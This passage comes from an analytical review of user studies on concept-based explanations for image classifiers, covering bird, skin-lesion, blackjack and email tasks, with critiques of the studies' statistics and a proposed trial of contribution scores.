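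The "NOT" labels in the same team's charts could help a user notice that the model missed the blue crown. If the baseline gives absent concepts a nonzero contribution score, the list for class A can include "NOT blue crown", which the user can check against the photograph. The missing crown ties for first place when the baseline is "undecided". When the baseline is the average training bird, the crown comes last, so a short list would leave it out.

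The labels are also easy to misread. In the charts for single images, "NOT" marks a below-average value, but in the diagrams of class weights it marks a negative weight. "NOT blue crown" could mean either that this bird has a below-average value for blue crown or that a blue crown counts against the species in general. If a species normally has a striped wing, "NOT striped wing" appears in an image chart with a negative contribution, and the reader has to work through a double negative. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided confusing the crowdworkers by showing them only concepts with positive values and positive weights, but this also removed the labels that could reveal a missed concept.

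### How many concepts people can check

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how people cope with concept lists of different lengths. They recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The photographs showed places such as shops, towns and homes. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, as in a linear class predictor, but was fitted to imitate an ordinary scene classifier that had already been trained.

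Each participant marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in a photograph. The interface used these marks to calculate scores for four possible classes, and the participant then tried to pick the class the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts. Each participant judged ten photographs, but the team cut this to five for the 32-concept group because the task had become too long.

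| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of the class that scored highest based on the participant's marks. The team had selected photographs for which perfect marks would always lead to the model's answer, so the shortfall of about 35 percentage points comes from mistakes in recognising concepts. The differences between the four groups are small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviation 22 to 30 points).

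These results matter when a user compares the list with the photograph. Even with eight concepts, participants overlooked more than a quarter of those present. A user who overlooks a feature that the model correctly detected will mistake the detection for an error. Checking a model's list may be easier than marking concepts from scratch, because the user knows what to look for, but bird concepts such as nape colour are probably harder for most people to identify than the objects in a room.

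Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants how many concepts they preferred in an explanation, showing them how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model's output. In response, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts.

This limit is based mainly on people's preferences, since performance does not change sharply at 32 concepts. Recognition had already fallen by almost 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts, while accuracy in predicting the model's output hardly changed. The team suggests that developers debugging a model may accept longer lists than other users. The team also left out photographs for which the explanation and the model disagreed, and asked people to predict the model's output, not whether it was right. The results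 therefore indicate how much people can check, but not whether checking would help them foresee errors.

### The concepts people expect a model to use

A user who finds a list odd may simply disagree with the model about which features matter. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) compared people's choices with those of a model. Thirty people from the US each saw 30 bird photographs and selected which of 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or bill shape, were relevant for predicting the species, giving 900 selections in total.

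Their model can classify a bird from any subset of the 28 groups. Its class predictor receives the concept values and a list of the concepts in use, so it can distinguish an excluded concept from an absent one. For each photograph, the most accurate selection method starts with all 28 groups and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the prediction most certain. The model was most accurate with six groups, at 76.1%, compared with 75.3% with all 28.

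For every number of groups, the model was less accurate when it had to use the groups that people had selected than when it used the same number drawn at random. People often chose shape and bill length, which the selection method rarely kept. They seldom chose nape colour or the colour under the tail, and some said they had trouble understanding these concepts. Different people's selections for the same photograph differed by 9.6 groups on average.

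People's choices may still have been sensible for a person classifying the birds. Barker and colleagues stress that they measured how useful the concepts were to the model, and that the result could differ if people did the classifying. Their participants were also not necessarily bird experts. Because the model learned from class-level labels, "nape colour" can be a reliable clue for it even in a photograph where the nape is out of view, which is not true for a birdwatcher.

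A user who expects the model to rely on the same features they would could therefore overrule a correct prediction because nape colour and under-tail colour at the top of the list look like a fault. They could also accept a wrong prediction because the list starts with shape and bill length, which are familiar but may do little to distinguish the predicted species from its closest alternatives.

Showing only the six groups the model needs would give the user a short, complete list, but it could make errors harder to notice. The method selects groups that leave the model certain of its answer, right or wrong. For a misclassified gull, it may keep the concepts that favour the wrong species and remove those that would have raised doubts.

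## What trials with people have found

Furby and colleagues proposed contribution scores in 2023 but left testing them with users for later. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people worked alongside a concept bottleneck model, but neither tested contribution scores. Participants saw the predicted class, the concepts ordered by predicted value, a slider for changing each value and, in some groups, a heatmap for each concept. Furby's thesis describes these screens in detail and mentions no contribution percentages. The results therefore concern concept values and are only indirect evidence about contribution scores.

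Trials of explanations measure at least four things: whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict the model's answer, whether they notice its errors, and whether they decide better with its help. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, a birdwatcher who has learned that a model calls every grey gull a California gull can predict its answer for any grey gull without knowing which of those answers are wrong. The claim that contribution scores help users learn a model's error boundary is about noticing errors.

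### Clinicians judging skin images

In the first study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs. Each photograph showed either a malignant melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and then one of the two diagnoses. Its diagnosis was right for seven of the ten photographs. Every clinician could move the sliders, and one of the two groups also had heatmaps.

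The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. Those with heatmaps scored 81.7% and those without scored 75.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small (p = 0.09). Clinicians who changed at least one concept value during the study scored 78.6%, against 78.0% for those who never did. No group worked without the model, and none saw the diagnosis without the concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts improved anyone's decisions.

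Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes. Only 14 of these changed the predicted diagnosis. The changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but the model's answers did not improve, unlike in the simulated corrections by Koh and colleagues. Furby and colleagues suggest that the clinicians corrected concepts that the model gave little weight.

A contribution score might have helped here by showing people which of the 22 concepts counted most before they moved any sliders. It would have been an imperfect guide, because this model's class predictor has two layers, so a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of changing it. The group that had heatmaps made only 11 of the 93 changes, so the heatmaps may have discouraged people from exploring.

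In their comments, a third of the clinicians questioned the concepts' usefulness or meaning. One had not used them, and another thought the system might suit students or doctors other than dermatologists.

### Agreement as a stand-in for trust

Furby and colleagues measured trust by the agreement rate, which is how often a person's final answer matches the model's. They describe the result as a comparison between participants who intervened and participants who did not. But the percentages fit a comparison between the 32 photographs on which a clinician changed a concept and the 88 on which nobody did. Some of the 88 come from clinicians who changed concepts on other photographs.

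| | Photographs | Agreed with the model's first answer | Agreed with its last answer | Agreed with any answer it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept changed | 88 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| At least one concept changed | 32 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 78.1% |

The researchers conclude from the table that interventions increased clinicians' trust in the model and made that trust better justified. Without interventions, clinicians agreed with the model more often than its accuracy of 70% warranted. With them, clinicians agreed with its first answer 65.6% of the time, much closer to 70%, and agreement then rose to 78.1% as they tried out changes.

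The rise to 78.1% is largely due to how agreement was counted. There were only two possible diagnoses, so once a change had flipped the model's answer, the model had given both, and whichever one the clinician chose counted as agreement. Agreement with the model's last answer was 65.6%, the same as with its first.

Clinicians were probably more inclined to use the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would also explain the lower agreement on the 32 photographs, and more simply than better-judged trust does. The reported p-value of 0.03 can't rule this out, and it comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test on the same counts gives about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both tests also treat the 120 judgements as independent, although they came from 12 people looking at the same ten photographs.

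People can agree with a model about as often as it is right and still trust it at the wrong times. Suppose a model is right on seven of ten photographs and a clinician agrees with it on seven, so the agreement rate and the model's accuracy are both 70%. If the clinician agrees with the seven correct answers, the clinician gets all ten right. If the clinician agrees with the three wrong answers and four of the correct ones, the clinician gets only four right.

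The useful figures are how often the clinicians accepted the model's correct answers and how often they accepted its wrong ones. The paper doesn't report these, but they can be estimated from the totals because the task had only two possible answers. The clinicians agreed with the model's first answer in 93 of 120 cases and were right in 94. If the model was right in 84 cases, they accepted about nine in ten of its correct answers and about half of its wrong ones. They could tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent, but this ability may have come entirely from their training rather than from the concepts.

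Agreeing more with a system can make people's decisions less accurate. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested different kinds of explanation with 28 health professionals who made decisions about breast cancer. The participants trusted the system more when it displayed high confidence, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. When it displayed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer. The experiment concerned confidence scores, not concepts, but a user could easily mistake a contribution score such as "yellow underparts: 50%" for the model's confidence. Anyone who tests contribution scores should check for this misreading.

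### Blackjack with a model that misreads cards

In the second study by Furby and colleagues, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack each. In 14 of those games, a model suggested a move based on a picture of the cards. Its concepts were the player's total, whether the player held an ace worth 11, the dealer's first card and whether the dealer had more than one card. A move counted as correct if a published strategy guide recommended it.

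Half of the players had a model that chose the right move for 98.9% of test pictures. The other half had one that managed 81.3%. The team had trained this second model on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design from those in the game, so it often misread these two ranks. This gave it an error boundary that players could in principle discover. (When the paper compares the players' agreement with the models' accuracy, it quotes 99.8% and 96.4%, which are the accuracies for concepts. Players agreed with the less accurate model 74.6% of the time. That is about 7 points below its real accuracy, not 22.)

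Each model had four groups of 13 players. The table splits the groups with sliders by whether players used them.

| What players saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and the top three concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, all concepts and sliders: never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, all concepts and sliders: used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
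| The same with heatmaps: sliders never used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same with heatmaps: sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Showing three concepts raised the share of correct moves by 6.4 percentage points with the accurate model and by 3.3 with the other. Across both models, the gain was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042) but would not be in a two-tailed test (p of about 0.08). The team also ran several such tests without correcting for their number, so the result is promising but tentative.

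Interventions brought no significant gain. The p-value was 0.27 when the team compared players who used the sliders with all the others who had not, and 0.195 when they compared them only with players who had sliders and left them alone. (The paper's overall averages, 83.3% for players who intervened and 84.7% for those who did not, seem to have swapped labels. All four subgroups that intervened scored at least 83.4%, so their average cannot be 83.3%.)

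With the less accurate model, players who used the sliders outscored those who ignored them by 8.6 points without heatmaps and 3.1 with them. One would hope for a benefit here, because there were errors to correct. But players chose whether to use the sliders, and the more attentive ones may have both used them and played better. With the accurate model, every group with sliders scored below the group that saw three concepts and had no sliders. Furby suggests that interventions misled people when there was nothing to fix. The lower scores could also be due to chance, since each group had 13 players, or to the longer list of concepts.

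The agreement rates have the same fault as those in the clinicians' study. The researchers report that interventions significantly increased agreement, from 77.1% to 86.7% (p = 0.041), but the higher figure counts agreement with any move the model suggested, not only its first. Players agreed with the model's first suggestion 76.7% of the time on moves where they intervened and 77.1% of the time where they did not.

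### Who noticed the misread cards

The study's closest test of players' mental models was a free comment at the end, which Furby sorted by whether the player had recognised what was wrong with the model. The study did not ask players to predict the model's moves or say when it would fail. No player identified every fault of the less accurate model, but some identified part of the problem: 2 of 13 who saw only the move, 2 of 13 who also saw three concepts, 7 of 13 who had all concepts and sliders, and 5 of 13 who had heatmaps as well.

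Of the 26 players with sliders, 12 noticed something true about the model's errors, compared with 4 of the 26 without. This is the most encouraging result in either study for the idea that concepts help people learn an error boundary. It doesn't show whether the sliders or the longer list of concepts made the difference, because the groups without sliders saw three concepts at most. Comments are also a rough measure, since a player who noticed a fault may not have written it down.

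Seeing three concept values alone apparently didn't help people with this kind of learning, though it may have helped them choose moves. One player who saw no concepts still worked out that the model seemed to count every ace as 1. Others wrongly concluded that the model couldn't add, when it had misread a card. When the player's total is shown as a concept, people can easily spot a wrong total, but they can't tell from it which card caused the error. A contribution score wouldn't identify the card either, because it covers only the step from concepts to class.

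### Two larger trials with six concepts

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier studies for using small groups and for asking people to set yes-or-no concepts with continuous sliders. They also say the studies lacked the control groups needed to separate the effects of the model, the concepts and the interventions. Their own two trials had 705 participants after exclusions, with at least 85 in each condition.

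In one trial, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they judged whether a bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or the similar Savannah sparrow. Both models had six concepts and a linear class predictor. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight of them.

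One group worked alone, a second saw the model's answer, a third saw the answer and the concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could click on a concept to switch it on or off and see how the answer changed. The researchers told participants in the email trial which class each concept favoured, but not how much weight it carried.

| Accuracy | No model | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Clickable concepts |
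|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In the email trial, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than they did alone. In the sparrow trial, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working without the model. Showing concepts did not significantly improve on showing the model's answer alone in either trial.

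The concepts seem to have helped people recognize when the model was wrong. When it misclassified an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). The overall figures imply that both groups scored about 87% on emails the model had classified correctly, so the concepts don't seem to have made people more suspicious of right answers. Only two emails in ten were misclassified, so the 13-point gain on those emails raises overall accuracy by less than 3 points.

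The benefit appeared even though the model was poor at detecting some of its concepts. On the full test set, it found only 7% of the emails labelled as urging the reader to open an attachment. However, the researchers had removed senders' addresses and other clues that were not among the six concepts. In a real inbox, people could use those clues, so the concepts might help less.

The sparrow trial did not replicate this result. The overall figures imply that when the model was wrong, people were right roughly 55% of the time if they saw only its answer and 50% if they also saw the concepts. With clickable concepts, they were right 60% of the time. People without the model scored about 70% on the same birds, so its wrong answers may have misled the others, although none of these differences was significant.

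About a third of the people who could click on concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people shown only the answer (p = 0.049). They conclude that people need to interact with the model to get the full benefit. But excluding the least active people from only one group undoes the random assignment. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that self-selection can't explain the whole gain because the same exclusion brought no comparable gain in the email trial. It did still raise the odds of a correct answer in that trial, from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without the model.

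The sparrow trial also excluded 209 of its 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The group without the model failed these checks far more often than the others, so comparisons with that group deserve some caution.

People changed concepts that the model had got wrong more often than those it had got right. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. With the emails, where the concepts are harder to judge, they changed 22% and 9%. They left two thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts unchanged, even though there were only six to check and the researchers had picked photographs in which all six were visible.

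A further analysis of the sparrow data suggests that concept errors can lead people to reject correct answers. Among people who could see the concepts but not click on them, each additional concept error lowered the odds of accepting a correct answer by about 28%. There was no such decline among people who could click. The first estimate alone is very uncertain, and the difference between the groups is only just significant (p = 0.042). The pattern is plausible, however, because someone who sees that the model has missed a white throat has a reason to doubt its answer, but clicking on the throat may show that the answer stays the same.

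Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups in either trial. People who had clicked on concepts agreed less with one statement, that the system could outperform a novice. Their lower agreement may be a reasonable response to seeing the system's mistakes.

### Liking an explanation and predicting the model

In many other studies, people say which explanation they prefer. In one on concept weights, from the Middle East Technical University (METU), participants see an image with explanations from two concept bottleneck models and choose which is more "informative and faithful". They consider whether the concepts are visible and whether the weights reflect what should matter for the prediction. They judge 20 pairs in about ten minutes.

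People can judge whether an explanation is informative but not whether it is faithful, which depends on what happens inside the model. If a model identifies orioles by black eyes, a faithful explanation would list black eyes first, but most people would prefer an unfaithful one that listed yellow underparts. A study of this kind therefore measures how well the weights match people's expectations. Barker and colleagues found that those expectations poorly predict what the model needs.

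Preferences for concept explanations also vary with the type of data. Furby's review of earlier studies includes two by Jeyakumar and colleagues. In one, people favoured concept explanations for activities in videos, but in the other, with sensor data, 75 people ranked them below other formats.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave 240 people the harder task of identifying which attributes a classifier relied on. They built artificial images so that they could control how much each attribute mattered to the classifier. Participants in the baseline group, who compared various images with the model's predictions for them, did better than those who had concept-based explanations. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change, worked about as well as the baseline overall and better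 for some attributes.

Software found the concepts used in this experiment inside an ordinary network, without names or labels from people. As Furby points out, the result may not carry over to a concept bottleneck model. It still matters for choosing control groups. If people can learn what a model relies on from examples of its behaviour, then an explanation has to help them more than those examples do, not just more than having no information.

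The closest evidence on weights comes from a simpler kind of model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) separately measures how well people can predict a model's output, how far they depart from its advice, and whether they detect its errors. The researchers varied the number of features and whether people could see inside the model. Seeing a linear model's weights helped people predict its output when it had few features, but it made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. Contribution scores are built from such weights, so they could have the same effect, helping users understand how the model reached "oriole" but making them less likely to notice when the bird was something else.

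Contribution scores have a somewhat better chance of helping people than the weights of an ordinary linear model, because the inputs to a concept bottleneck model's linear layer are themselves predictions, which a person can check against the photograph. An ordinary linear model's inputs are usually given facts, so seeing the weights offers no similar way to find a mistake.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what a model would answer, and how the answer would change if the input changed slightly. They found evidence that people are less accurate when the model uses more arithmetic operations, even if it is a simple model. Contribution scores already include the multiplication, so they should help users, particularly in working out how the answer would change.

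### A trial that would test contribution scores

The sparrow experiment needs only a few changes to become a direct test of contribution scores. It has a linear class predictor, six concepts that most people can recognise, and photographs in which every concept is visible. Because there are only two species, the score measures the evidence for one against the other, so each contribution is contrastive. The model codes absent concepts as −1 and present ones as +1, so absent concepts also contribute, and the display would have to show them.

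The trial should look for something that contribution scores can provide and concept values can't. Suppose "striped chest" has a weight of 2.4 towards "Savannah sparrow", "white throat" has 0.1, and the other four concepts contribute 1.5 in total. If the encoder reads all six correctly for a Savannah sparrow, the score is 4.0. A misread concept changes sign, with these results:

| Misread concept | Score | Model's answer | Share of the misread concept |
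|---|---|---|---|
| White throat | −0.1 + 3.9 = 3.8 | Savannah, correct | 2.5% |
| Striped chest | −2.4 + 1.6 = −0.8 | Le Conte's, wrong | 60% |

The last column gives absolute shares, out of a total of 4.0. Someone who sees only the concept values finds one mistake in each case and can't tell which one matters. Someone who also sees the shares can ignore the mistake about the throat and overrule the model because of the mistake about the chest. If contribution scores work, people who have them should accept more of the correct answers that come with a harmless concept error, and reject more of the wrong answers. If the scores only make the model look more thorough, people will accept more of both the correct and the wrong answers.

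Five randomly assigned groups would separate the possible causes.

| Group | What it sees | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's answer | The starting point |
| 2 | The answer and the concepts | The effect of concept values |
| 3 | The same, with contribution scores | The effect of the scores |
| 4 | The same, with the percentages attached to the wrong concepts | The effect of merely seeing numbers |
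| 5 | The answer and clickable concepts | Whether scores can replace trying things out |

Group 4 is important because people may be impressed by percentages alone. The researchers would have to tell these participants afterwards that the numbers were false. Group 5 is important because a third of people never click, and a score requires no action.

Participants would first see a set of photographs and be told the true species after each one, so that they could learn when the model fails. This stage can't be very short, because one worker in the game by Bansal and colleagues took about 45 rounds to learn a rule with two features. There is some evidence that people can learn from concept explanations. Bogani and colleagues describe an experiment by Das and colleagues in which people played a game alone, then with such explanations, then alone again. They improved more than people who got no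 explanations, but each condition had only 15 people.

The test would then use a second set of new photographs, without feedback. For each photograph, participants would say whether they expect the model to be right and then name the species themselves. For some, they would also predict whether the model's answer would change if a given concept were flipped. Questions about preference and trust would come last. The main results would be the share of the model's correct answers that participants accept and, separately, the share of its wrong answers that they accept.

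The number of people a test needs depends largely on how many of the model's wrong answers each person sees. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of wrong answers that people reject, with 80% power in a two-tailed test at the 5% level, each group needs about 350 independent judgements. Judgements by the same person are not independent. If their correlation is 0.1, each group needs about 190 people when each person sees two wrong answers, or about 75 when each sees eight. A test of 32 photographs with eight wrong answers would keep the model's accuracy at 75%. The study with clinicians had 12 participants in total and three wrong answers.

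If the scores make no difference with six concepts and two species, they are unlikely to help with 112 concepts and 200 species, where the names are harder to check and the contribution is divided among many related concepts. If they do help, the next trial should involve clinicians and use concept labels that specialists have checked for each image. It should also include one group that works without the model and another that sees only its diagnosis.
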